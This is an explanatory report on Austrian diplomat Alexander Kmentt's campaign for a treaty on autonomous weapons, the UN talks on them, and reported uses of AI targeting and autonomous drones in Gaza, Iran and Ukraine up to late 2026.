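# Alexander Kmentt on AI in current wars and the time left to regulate autonomous weapons

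## Who is Alexander Kmentt, and what has he warned about?

Alexander Kmentt is an Austrian diplomat and a leading advocate of an international treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves once a person has switched them on. He ran the disarmament department of Austria's foreign ministry from 2011 to 2016 and again from 2021. Since December 2025 he has been Austria's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, where states have been discussing these weapons since 2014. He mainly warns that armed forces are building artificial intelligence into weapons faster than governments are agreeing on rules. He expects the weapons to be cheap and to spread to many states and armed groups, and he thinks rules will then be far harder to agree on.

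### From nuclear weapons to autonomous ones

Kmentt joined the foreign ministry in 1994 and first went to Geneva in 2000, according to UN Geneva's *New Permanent Representative of Austria Presents Credentials to the Director-General* (2025). He worked at the Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum for negotiating disarmament treaties. In his *Statement to the Conference on Disarmament* (2026), he recalled that when he arrived, delegates had already spent three years failing to agree even on a programme of work. When he returned as ambassador 26 years later, he found the forum in a worse state and blamed "veto mindsets" and obstruction. He makes much the same complaint about the talks on autonomous weapons.

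His reputation, though, comes from the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes him as one of the treaty's architects. In December 2014 he organised a conference in Vienna on how nuclear weapons harm people. It covered the physical effects of a detonation, the damage to health from producing and testing the weapons, and the lack of any capacity to handle the emergency afterwards. Delegations from 158 states attended, and Britain and the United States took part for the first time in that series of meetings. Voters in an online poll then chose him as the year's leading figure in arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *2014 Arms Control Person of the Year Announced* (2014).

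Kmentt also conceived the pledge Austria made at the close of that conference, to work to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" nuclear weapons. According to UNODA, 135 states came to support it. The treaty followed in July 2017 and entered into force in January 2021, according to the UN Information Service (2022), and its parties elected Kmentt president of their first meeting in June 2022. In between, he took a sabbatical at King's College London and wrote a book about how the campaign had succeeded. Its success is open to argument. A large group of smaller states can write a prohibition without the powers that own the weapons, but those powers can stay outside it, and no nuclear-armed state has joined this treaty.

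### What an autonomous weapon is, and what it is not

States have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Kmentt (2025), in *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, uses the common working definition of systems that, once a human has activated them, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross describes them in nearly the same way. Fersen (2026), in *Genfer Killerroboter-Konferenz*, cites the Red Cross's examples of systems long in service, such as air and missile defences and the devices on tanks that shoot down incoming projectiles. Many of these follow simple fixed rules and contain no AI. The Red Cross considers autonomous weapons more problematic the longer they operate and the larger the area they cover, because it becomes harder to predict whom they will hit.

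In AI-assisted targeting, by contrast, software proposes or ranks targets and people decide whether to strike. Rohrbach (2026) makes the same distinction in *Maschine am Abzug* ("Machine on the trigger"), writing that AI already contributes to killing by suggesting who should die, and that the open question is whether it may also make the decision and carry it out inside a weapon.

Suppose an army wants to destroy rocket launchers in a valley. If it uses targeting software, the software searches drone footage and marks twelve likely launchers, and an officer accepts or rejects each one before anybody fires. If it uses an autonomous weapon, the officer sends a drone into the valley, and the drone's sensors and software determine which objects count as launchers and when to strike them. The officer's last decision then comes before anyone knows what the targets will be. In practice the difference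 can be much smaller, because an officer who accepts every proposal within seconds also decides very little.

Kmentt speaks about both autonomous weapons and AI used in military decisions. He names Ukraine and Gaza as early examples of AI changing war but doesn't specify which kind of system he means. In April 2026, in remarks published in the *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium* (2026), he mentioned autonomous weapons and "the use of AI in military decision-making" in the same sentence. The treaty he asks for would cover autonomous weapons, so a report about targeting software can support his claim that AI is changing war but provide little information about the weapons he wants to regulate.

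The underlying legal concern is human control. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain from attacks that would cause civilians disproportionate harm, and take precautions. These duties were written for people. Kmentt argues that a commander who cannot understand a system, predict its behaviour, or limit where and for how long it operates can neither be sure of obeying the law nor fairly answer for breaking it. Human control means having the understanding, limits and power to intervene that would solve both problems, but how much of it is enough remains in dispute.

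The two-tier approach, the proposal with the most support, would have states prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulate the rest. Even its supporters disagree about where the prohibition should begin, and Kmentt writes that a small group of states would rather set no limits.

### Who decides what

Most of the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met since 2017 to discuss autonomous weapons and make recommendations to them, but cannot make law. In 2019 the parties agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that humans stay responsible for decisions to use these weapons. In 2023 they gave the group until 2026 to work out "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging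 its nature", meaning the possible contents of a text, without deciding whether it would be binding. In the UN General Assembly, every UN member has a vote and none has a veto. Its resolutions on such matters are not binding, but it can commission reports, convene meetings and put pressure on the CCW talks in Geneva.

The experts' discussions have had some effect. Wiegold (2026), in *UN und Rotes Kreuz dringen auf Regeln für autonome Waffensysteme*, observes that the German armed forces have adopted the idea of human control suited to the context in their own AI policy. But he notes that, as of August 2026, the experts had debated but not negotiated.

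Austria has used the Assembly to push for regulation of autonomous weapons. In 2022, 70 states joined a statement on the issue. In 2023, Austria and partners from several regions, including Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, introduced the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which stressed the urgency of the problem and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Kmentt says this route is meant to "democratize" the discussion, since many countries are not parties to the CCW or cannot afford to send people to Geneva.

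Kmentt says 164 states voted in favour in 2023 and 166 voted for the follow-up resolution in December 2024. This doesn't establish that support rose, because the two figures may come from different stages of voting. States vote on such a resolution first in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then in the full Assembly. Computer Weekly dates the first committee vote to November 2023, but Kmentt doesn't say which stage his 2023 figure comes from. His 2024 figure is probably from the full Assembly, given the December date.

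The United Nations published the Secretary-General's report, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, in July 2024. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reviewed the 58 submissions from states and groups of states and counted 47 states in favour of some form of prohibition or regulation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*. That category is broad and includes governments that want very different things. The 2024 resolution led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025, the Assembly's first meeting devoted to the subject. In a third resolution, in 2025, the Assembly called on the expert group to finish its set of elements.

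### The Vienna conference of April 2024

Between the first resolution and the second, Austria held a conference called "Humanity at the Crossroads" at the Hofburg palace in Vienna. The Bloomberg report *AI takes center stage in target selection and strikes* (Tirone, 2024) calls Kmentt the conference's architect. More than 1,000 people attended on 29 and 30 April, including officials from 144 countries, according to Klare (2024), *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*. Kmentt co-moderated a panel with Costa Rica's ambassador in Geneva and spoke in the closing session, according to the programme in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The outline for his panel, in *Humanity at the Crossroads* (2024), lists an arms race, a lower threshold for military confrontation and the spread of autonomous weapons to armed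 groups and terrorists as reasons to act.

The conference's best-known line, "This is the Oppenheimer moment of our generation", came from Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister and the conference's chair. He was referring to the physicist who helped to build the atomic bomb and later argued for controls on it. Kmentt has since used the comparison too, but he presents it as one already in use.

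In his closing summary, Schallenberg found "strong convergence" on the two tiers, prohibiting some systems and regulating the others. States agreed less about where to negotiate. According to Klare, the majority, including Austria, Brazil, Egypt, Germany, Mexico, Pakistan and South Africa, favoured negotiating a treaty, preferably through the General Assembly, while Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey, Britain and the United States preferred to stay with the CCW. By the start of 2025, 40 states had endorsed the summary, compared with the 135 that eventually endorsed the nuclear pledge over a period of years.

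### The warnings, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, the month of the first committee vote, Kmentt was Austria's chief negotiator on autonomous weapons. "This is really one of the most significant inflection points for humanity", he told the New York Times, in a report that OODA Loop excerpted as *As A.I.-Controlled Killer Drones Become Reality, Nations Debate Limits*. He was talking about what role humans should play in the use of force, which he called a matter of security, law and ethics.

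Five months later he sounded more doubtful about treaties. He told Bloomberg during the Vienna conference that "a classical approach to arms control doesn't work" because the thing to be controlled is a combination of technologies with both civilian and military uses, not a single weapon that inspectors could count. Tirone took him to imply that countries might have to make do with export controls and existing humanitarian law instead of a grand new treaty.

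Kmentt probably did not change his mind much after making this remark, although it fits poorly with what he wrote later. Tirone presents it as a short-term forecast, and in its submission to the UN that same year, Austria backed the call by the Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross for a binding treaty by 2026. The two-tier approach also avoids part of the difficulty, since it sets conditions on finished weapons and their use but does not restrict cameras and chips. It does not stop these components from spreading, however, and in 2026 Kmentt was still pointing out that many of them are dual-use.

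He made his case most fully in an article in the American journal Arms Control Today in January 2025. He wrote it while head of the disarmament department, but it carries a note that the views are his own and not necessarily the government's. In it he asks the expert group to recommend negotiations on a binding two-tier instrument, and to do so by the end of 2025, a year before its deadline.

He also complains there that the Geneva talks are too narrow. They deal with the law of war, but he expects police forces and border guards to use autonomous weapons too, and human rights law sets different standards for that use. He objects in particular to machines that target people. He argues that they strip their victims of dignity, and that those that sort people into demographic groups may reproduce the biases in their training data. He thought the expert group's draft of November 2024 was otherwise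 promising, but said that even it did not deal effectively with weapons aimed at people.

In May 2025, as the New York consultations opened, Kmentt told Reuters, "Time is really running out to put in some guardrails." He referred to the "nightmare scenarios" of noted experts without describing any. KSL carried the Reuters report as *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*.

In April 2026 he spoke, now as ambassador, to a meeting of the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue centred on Southeast Asia. He said autonomous weapons and military AI are not science fiction "but they are a reality". He warned of "a race to the bottom" in which states undermine existing law, and of a perhaps unprecedented risk that the weapons would reach armed groups. He was more hopeful about the Geneva talks than he had been the year before. He said the expert group was "close to the finishing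 line" and the CCW's review conference in November would be the critical moment. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the conference ended with a mandate to begin drafting an instrument, but not to negotiate a binding ban.

Others made the same appeal in the second half of the year. The UN and the Red Cross renewed theirs on 25 August, warning that "the risks have intensified", according to the Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). On 30 November, every party on the foreign affairs committee of Austria's parliament voted for a ban on autonomous weapons, according to APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026). Although the 2025 article is a personal text, the vote suggests that Kmentt's position has support across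 parties in Austria.

### The argument behind the warnings

Put together, these statements make a chain of four claims, and the 2025 article contains nearly all of it.

Kmentt's argument starts from the claim that AI is already changing how wars are fought. He cites Ukraine and Gaza as evidence in a single sentence and spends more time on why militaries invest in AI. They want speed, efficiency and fewer deaths among their own soldiers.

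"These are not WMD", Kmentt told the ASEAN meeting, referring to weapons of mass destruction. He said companies are selling autonomous weapons at relatively low prices and the weapons will spread easily. In his earlier work on nuclear policy, by contrast, the danger lay with a handful of governments.

He then argues that diplomacy is slower than the technology. He attributes this to politics rather than the difficulty of the subject, and calls the procedural barriers "excuses for political choices". He writes that Russia has used procedural tactics to delay the expert group, and that other states developing the weapons have shown little interest in a binding agreement. He also says some governments favoured the CCW as the forum in 2016 because they knew its working methods would let them block progress. Many countries of the Global South do not take part.

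Finally, Kmentt claims that delay makes rules harder to establish, because states will struggle to reverse course once the weapons are widespread. All the urgency in his interviews depends on this claim, but he argues for it less than for any other. His main support is a historical parallel. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, called for controls after 1945, but Cold War politics overrode their appeals and a long arms race followed.

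## What have AI targeting and autonomous drones done in current wars?

In January 2025 Kmentt cited Ukraine and Gaza as early examples of AI changing the human role in war. In his ASEAN remarks of April 2026 he called autonomous weapons and AI in military decisions "a reality". He named no system, so the evidence has to come from journalists, researchers and the armed forces. There is much more evidence on software that helps people choose targets than on weapons that select targets on their own.

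### From surveillance to target lists in Gaza

The Israeli magazine +972 revealed the Lavender system in April 2024, citing Israeli sources. *Data-driven deaths*, a later investigation by the newspaper The National, drew on security sources, outside experts and an Israeli officer to describe how the targeting process works.

Israel has gathered years of footage, phone records, messages and social media posts from Gaza's two million people, along with files on Palestinians whom its intelligence services already consider members of Hamas or other armed groups. Lavender reportedly uses this data to give each person a suspicion score, which also suggests how senior that person may be. Gospel proposes places to target. Israel's armed forces described it on their websites in 2021 as a tool for identifying fixed targets such as tunnels and fighters' homes. A third program, Where's Daddy?, detects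 when a listed person has reached a particular place, often home. That may explain why most strikes on targets identified by AI hit buildings.

An operator then sees the proposed target and the system's confidence in it as a percentage, such as 83.5%. By one account in The National, the proposal next goes to a more senior intelligence officer, who considers how many civilians the strike might kill. By another account in the same article, the system lets operators act without waiting for senior officers. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters for judging how much human control there was.

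Lavender reportedly held data on as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House told The National she had heard that operators spent about 20 seconds confirming a target, "just to double-check that they were male". At that speed, one operator could confirm all 37,000 in about five 40-hour weeks.

+972 put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent. If that rate held for everyone on the list, some 3,700 people would have been wrongly listed. The National reports that operators routinely accept confidence levels as low as 80 per cent. If the system's confidence levels are accurate, one in five people scored at exactly 80 per cent is the wrong person, but most people on the list may score higher. Chris Daniels, a former British army officer who works for a machine-learning company, said the required confidence could drop to 60 per cent for a senior figure and rise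 to 95 per cent for a minor one. None of these figures comes from an independent test.

According to +972's sources, operators also had permission to kill 15 or 20 civilians to kill one low-ranking member of Hamas. If that is right, people set a rule that could lead to more civilian deaths than the software's mistakes, and a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have changed the rule.

Israel's military denies that software decides whom to strike. It told The National that Lavender recommends people for an intelligence officer to look into, and that no tool it uses "creates a target" because a human must do that. It also called Lavender a "rules-based machine" and said people check its sources for accuracy. This denial is compatible with much of the reporting. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has formally created the target, but critics dispute whether that officer has exercised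 any judgement.

Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said no outsider knows whether the models generate the targets themselves. In Carnegie Council's *When the War Machine Decides* (2024), Brianna Rosen, who worked on the US National Security Council under President Obama, listed other unknowns, including which systems Israel uses, what safeguards it has against errors, and whether its officials can explain a given result. Attributing individual deaths to AI is even harder. A bomb killed Mohsen Obeid's parents and three sisters less than three minutes after two young men, presumably fighters, entered their building. The National concluded that AI had "almost certainly" flagged the men, but it inferred this from how the system reportedly works, without a record of what happened in that case.

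The increase in pace is better established, because Israel's military has said it uses AI to speed up targeting. Rosen cited a former head of the armed forces, who said that Israel had once produced 50 targets a year. In the 2021 Gaza conflict, he said, AI produced 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them. In the first two months of the war that began in October 2023, it attacked roughly 25,000 targets, more than four times as many as in earlier Gaza wars. Rosen did not claim to know how many of the deaths resulted from AI. Judging by these numbers, though, Kmentt was right that the work of officers in Gaza had shifted from finding targets towards checking those that software proposed.

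### The war with Iran

The United States has been more open about using such software. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN discussions, it has described using AI to identify potential targets and speed up decisions in the air and missile campaign it led against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Senior officials gave AI much of the credit for the campaign's pace and scale. The briefing also summarises press reports that US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System platform together with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets and help select munitions.

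In AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy said the Americans attacked as many as 1,000 targets a day. That figure doesn't show how many of the targets the software proposed or how carefully anyone reviewed them. Human Rights Watch reports that some critics blamed errors and civilian deaths on over-reliance on AI, but it does not present this as its own finding.

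Human Rights Watch's legal argument is more useful, and it also applies to Gaza. Whether a precaution is legally feasible depends partly on how much time attackers have. The group argues that a military that chooses a faster targeting method can't then use lack of time as an excuse for checking less. If courts and governments accepted this, having an officer at the end of the process would count for little unless the officer had time to think.

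### How a drone finishes an attack without its pilot

The pilot of a small attack drone normally watches its video and steers by radio. Jamming can break that link, often near the end of the flight, when the drone is low and close to a defended target. With onboard image recognition, the drone can complete the attack even if the link fails. While the link still works, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen. A computer in the drone then looks for that vehicle in each new camera frame, measures how far it has moved from the centre of the picture, and corrects the course.

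In this case a person has chosen the target and the software follows it. If the drone loses track of the target, it will usually miss. A drone that chooses its own targets may carry much the same camera and computer, but it attacks whatever it classifies as the kind of object developers trained it to recognise, without anyone marking a target on a screen. It will therefore attack a tractor if it misclassifies it as an armoured vehicle.

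Only that second kind clearly meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, and there was little sign of it for most of the war in Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to Ukraine's government who now works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, published a report on the subject in March 2025. She told Nover (2025), an interviewer for GZERO Media, that Ukraine's forces used separate functions such as autonomous navigation and target recognition, but "full autonomy is really far from actual deployment". Developers could already combine the two functions in one drone, but commanders wouldn't let it strike unless a human could stop it, because it made too many mistakes. The software once classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian one, though nobody died.

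Bondar knows many people in Ukraine's military and had no obvious reason to play down its technology. Her account weakens Kmentt's use of Ukraine as an example two months earlier, at least if he meant that machines had begun to make the decisions there. Ukrainian forces told her that they used drones for about 80 per cent of their strikes, but people were still choosing the targets. Her account gives little reassurance about later years, because the commanders' objection to autonomous weapons was practical and better software would remove it, and Ukraine had no law against such weapons.

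### The test near Bakhmut

Ukraine had reportedly already tried a fully autonomous attack. The magazine New Scientist published the claim on 10 June 2026, and Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) attributes it to "a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* identifies him as Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

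He said that Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front in what he called "Terminator Mode". In this mode the drones searched an area and attacked what they found, with no video feed and no way for anyone to intervene. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying that "everything it sees will be killed" and that his company has not repeated the trial. The test took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, and reportedly killed at least two Russian soldiers.

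Later writers differ widely in how confidently they treat this claim. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, states as fact that the drones killed soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds "if confirmed", which seems the better reading. All these accounts rely on one man, who sells drones and may benefit from a reputation for advanced ones. The drones sent nothing back, so whoever counted the dead must have done so by some other means.

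If he is right, though, this is the clearest known case of what Kmentt fears. The drones were targeting people, and by Kokhanovskyy's description they attacked everything in the area. Laurent Gisel, who heads the Red Cross unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, said in UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls* that this is hard to do lawfully because a soldier may surrender or be wounded, and a civilian may walk in after the launch. Nobody could have called off the attack, because there was no link to the drones.

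### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. Seven weeks later the New York Times reported that the drone responsible had found its target by itself. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators.

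The drones flew in a group of about six, carried cameras but no antennas, and sent no radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside them, which cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia doesn't sell them in Russia, but buyers can get them through resale markets, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted. It held terrain images for navigation, and its code indicated which kinds of object the developers had trained it to attack. The experts concluded that an operator had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and look there for something like a propane tank.

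A drone without an antenna has no pilot, but it could still be flying to a fixed point on a map, as cruise missiles have done for decades. Only the code shows that the drone was choosing among objects when it arrived, and the public has to rely on the reading of that code by Ukraine, a party to the war. Ukraine showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people doesn't appear in the New York Times article. Still, investigators had hardware and code to examine, which is far more than anyone has produced for the Bakhmut test.

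The drone apparently killed people it had not targeted. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says it failed to clear a building on its way to the tanks and exploded near sheltering civilians. He asks who intended the deaths, given that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He worries that once a drone is out of contact, a court can judge only what people did before launch, so commanders will escape blame for deaths they did not foresee. This is a serious problem for a drone that roams a wide area, but less so here, because somebody sent explosives to a particular petrol station in a city, and a court could ask that person what precautions they had taken.

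Zaporizhzhia may not remain an isolated case. Ukraine claims that Russia has been testing such drones there since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, though there are no reports of deaths from those. In May 2025, Khomenko's *New Russian Attack Drone Hunts Targets Without GPS or Human Control* relayed a Ukrainian report that a Russian drone with advanced autonomy had appeared on several fronts.

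### How widely have armies used autonomous weapons?

The day after the New York Times report, the UN and the Red Cross renewed their appeal for a treaty. Their leaders, Guterres and Spoljaric, warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target humans autonomously.

News outlets drew conflicting conclusions from this about whether the weapons were already in use. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reported that the "growing use" of autonomous and AI-guided weapons had prompted the appeal. The Associated Press reported that the UN and the Red Cross "haven't confirmed use on the battlefield". But Gisel told reporters that same day that autonomous weapons "are already used in the battlefield" (quoted in Larson, 2026, *World must rein in autonomous weapons*).

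The record of the UN press briefing (2026) clears up most of the confusion. Gisel said there was no confirmed evidence that anyone had used fully autonomous weapons to target human beings, though things were moving that way. He added that militaries had long used autonomous weapons, for example to defend ships, and that these had caused casualties among combatants. The Associated Press appears to have broadened his statement about targeting people into one about any use at all. When a journalist raised the three deaths in Ukraine, neither Gisel nor the UN's disarmament official would comment. According to the published account, that case would not have crossed the red line because the drone was looking for propane tanks, whereas the Bakhmut test, if confirmed, would have crossed it.

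By November, news reports still described such weapons as uncommon. AFP said they were not yet in widespread use, though analysts had seen them in Russia's war in Ukraine and in US attacks on Iran. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, said armies had deployed drones that strike independently in some select instances, but "widespread rollout hasn't happened". Campaigners for a treaty have reason to emphasise how far the weapons have spread, so the activists' statement is fairly good evidence that the weapons have not spread far.

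The evidence of autonomous attacks is not conclusive, partly because they are hard to detect. Gisel pointed out that some weapons can operate either by remote control or autonomously, and an observer on the ground may be unable to tell which mode a drone was in. The count also depends on how autonomous weapons are defined. Human Rights Watch includes Ukraine's Saker Scout drone, Russia's Lancet, Israel's Harpy and the Kargu-2, which forces in Libya reportedly used, among autonomous weapons that use AI in critical functions. By that definition, autonomous weapons have existed for several years and a number of armies already have them.

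In the article that cited Ukraine and Gaza, Kmentt wrote that widespread adoption "appears imminent", but almost two years later it had not happened. His statement of April 2026 was more accurate. By then, the United States was using AI to select targets in Iran and autonomous weapons had been used in combat, although the two most striking reports about them, from Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia, came out only after he spoke.

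### What a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out

The best-documented uses of AI in these wars would probably fall outside the treaty Kmentt wants, because Lavender, Gospel and Maven propose targets, but people approve them and fire. Rickli called the agenda of the November conference in Geneva "very narrow" for this reason. Rosen had gone further in 2024, arguing that attention to autonomous weapons had obscured the harm military AI was already doing "with humans fully in the loop".

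Kmentt accepts part of this. He told the ASEAN meeting that no single forum could deal with the full range of issues, particularly with "a broader lens on military AI", so Austria was also working through the General Assembly and the Human Rights Council. A treaty might also help indirectly. If governments agreed on how much a commander must understand about an autonomous weapon before launching it, they would find it harder to defend an officer who approves a software-generated target after 20 seconds. But the treaty would not require them to apply the same standard to that officer.

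Human Rights Watch supports a treaty on autonomous weapons but treats AI-assisted targeting as a separate problem. It asks governments to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they have safeguards, including enough time for people to make informed decisions. Without a rule like this, an army could comply with a treaty on autonomous weapons and still approve targets at Lavender's reported speed, constrained only by existing humanitarian law.

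## Why does Kmentt expect an arms race and a spread to armed groups?

By late 2026 armies had made little use of weapons that choose human targets by themselves, so Kmentt's warning is largely a forecast. He expects rival states to push one another into adopting autonomous weapons, and cheap versions to reach armed groups. He gives each prediction only a sentence or two in his 2025 article and his ASEAN remarks. Others have argued the same points more fully, though one of them rejects the term "arms race".

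### Speed, safety and the race to the bottom

Kmentt writes that armed forces want autonomous weapons partly for their speed, which puts pressure on rivals. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, explained this pressure on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He quoted Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. An army facing faster rivals might stop requiring human approval for each attack, even if it distrusted its own software.

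Kmentt's expectation of an arms race seems to conflict with his claim that the military advantage of weapons beyond human control "remains unclear at best", since governments would have little reason to race for weapons that offer no advantage. He makes that claim to persuade governments that they would give up little by accepting rules. Both claims can be true if governments misjudge the advantage or fear that a rival will find one. Scharre considers that fear the real danger. In an article excerpted by his think tank, CNAS (2019), he argued that countries that believe they are racing will all rush unsafe AI into service.

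Kmentt told the ASEAN meeting that the biggest threat was a "race to the bottom" on legal and ethical standards. If one army cuts the testing of its target-recognition software from a year to a month, its rival can either keep testing for a year and send older software to the front, or cut its own testing too. If both cut, neither gains an edge, and civilians face less thoroughly tested weapons from both sides. The law would still require precautions, but armies would accept weaker ones as sufficient.

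Autonomous weapons could also protect soldiers. A pilot who steers a drone by radio is away from the explosion, but the enemy may trace the signal. A drone without a radio link avoids that risk. Kmentt worries that a government with fewer of its own people at risk may use force more readily. Sudan's civil war offers some support for this. The UN Human Rights Office's *Türk issues high alert on widening Sudan conflict* quotes Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, as saying that growing reliance on drones there "allows hostilities to continue unabated". But piloted drones already keep most soldiers out of danger, so autonomy may add less to this problem than Kmentt implies.

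### When machines react to machines

Kmentt warns of escalation through "rapid, machine-driven interactions" without describing any. On 80,000 Hours, Scharre compared the danger to stock trading, where programs react to one another within milliseconds and have caused "flash crashes" before people could step in. A "flash war" might begin with two navies whose drones patrol the same strait and are allowed to defend themselves. One drone swerves, the other side's software classifies this as an attack and fires, and the first side's software fires back. Both programs have followed their instructions, and both governments learn about the fight after it has started. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices swing too sharply, but Scharre pointed out that there is no such mechanism in war.

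He also doubts that software can handle the vague orders that soldiers receive, such as to defend themselves without starting a war. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more than five. Scharre argues that an automated system would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do.

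Physical distance limits how fast a war can escalate. Missiles may need 20 minutes to arrive and an invasion takes days, which gives leaders some time to intervene. Scharre doesn't think a collision between drones would cause a full-scale war unless leaders were looking for an excuse. He thinks battles too fast for human control may be 30 or 40 years away, though he expects machines to take over cyberwarfare much sooner. Kmentt's escalation argument is therefore his most speculative, though Scharre's timetable may be too slow. Scharre predicted that even small tactical swarms were 15 to 20 years away, but in 2026 a small team in Russia was already writing software for one.

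### Is it an arms race?

Scharre says military AI is "clearly not an arms race" in the academic sense, in which two rivals drive each other's defence spending above normal levels, as they did with battleships in the early twentieth century. He cited a Bloomberg estimate, then a couple of years old, that AI took up about 1 per cent of the US defence budget. "That's not even a priority," he said. He sees a competition to adopt AI. The United States and China have access to roughly the same AI, and he thinks the US military is at least five years behind in using it, so a lead of six to twelve months for American AI companies would make no difference on the battlefield.

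The spending figures have since become less favourable to him. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" in the 2027 fiscal year, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). It had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems the year before. The new category is broader, so the real increase may be less than fourfold, and much of the money would buy drones, not AI. Even so, $53.6 billion is about 3.6 per cent of a $1.5 trillion request that was 42 per cent larger than the current budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

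*Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that in October the defence secretary was still seeking $50 billion of the requested money through reconciliation, a special budget procedure in Congress. But these weapons seem to be a priority. *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had said in June that the department would give up some of its most sophisticated weapons to buy "low-cost autonomous weapons" if reconciliation failed. Whether this is an arms race in Scharre's sense also depends on what rivals spend and why, which an American budget can't show. The general who helped to present the request pointed to the lessons of Ukraine.

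Kmentt's case depends little on spending. He describes an arms race as something to avoid, and Scharre expects much the same harm from military competition. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) lists loss of human control, faster warfare and inadequate testing among the risks. TIME reports that Scharre also worries that a lack of regulation or treaties could lead to a dangerous arms race. Scharre's objection does more to weaken Kmentt's comparison with the nuclear build-up after 1945. In a contest to adopt AI, the army that trains and organises its people best may win, and limits on the number of weapons would do little to slow the contest.

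### Cheap drones and armed groups

Few states have nuclear weapons, partly because the materials are rare and hard to make. When Kmentt says autonomous weapons "are not WMD", he means that no such barrier will limit their spread. Tirone reported that Costa Rica's foreign minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco, told the Vienna conference that students with a 3-D printer and basic programming knowledge could now make drones capable of causing widespread casualties.

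Defending against cheap drones can be expensive. An Iranian Shahed attack drone costs $35,000 or less to make, while the interceptors that US forces fire at them cost up to $3 million each, according to an editorial in the magazine Commonweal. At those prices, one interceptor costs as much as about 86 Shaheds.

This is close to the worst case for the defender, because $3 million is the top price and cheaper defences exist, including the drones Ukraine uses against other drones. An interceptor may also be worth its price if it saves a power station. The Shahed is a state's weapon, and its low price does not depend on an ability to choose its own targets. The comparison explains why drones of all kinds attract poorer forces, but it is weak evidence about autonomous ones in particular.

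In Sudan, drones have already spread to the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that has been fighting the army since April 2023. Both sides use them. Between January and October 2026, drones killed more than 1,630 of the 2,230 or so civilians whose deaths the UN could confirm, according to a UN press release carried in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). The release doesn't divide the deaths between the two sides, but it attributes 29 strikes on electricity facilities and fuel stations between 20 October and 4 November to the paramilitaries. Those strikes hit 11 states, cut off power far from the front and interrupted dialysis and surgery.

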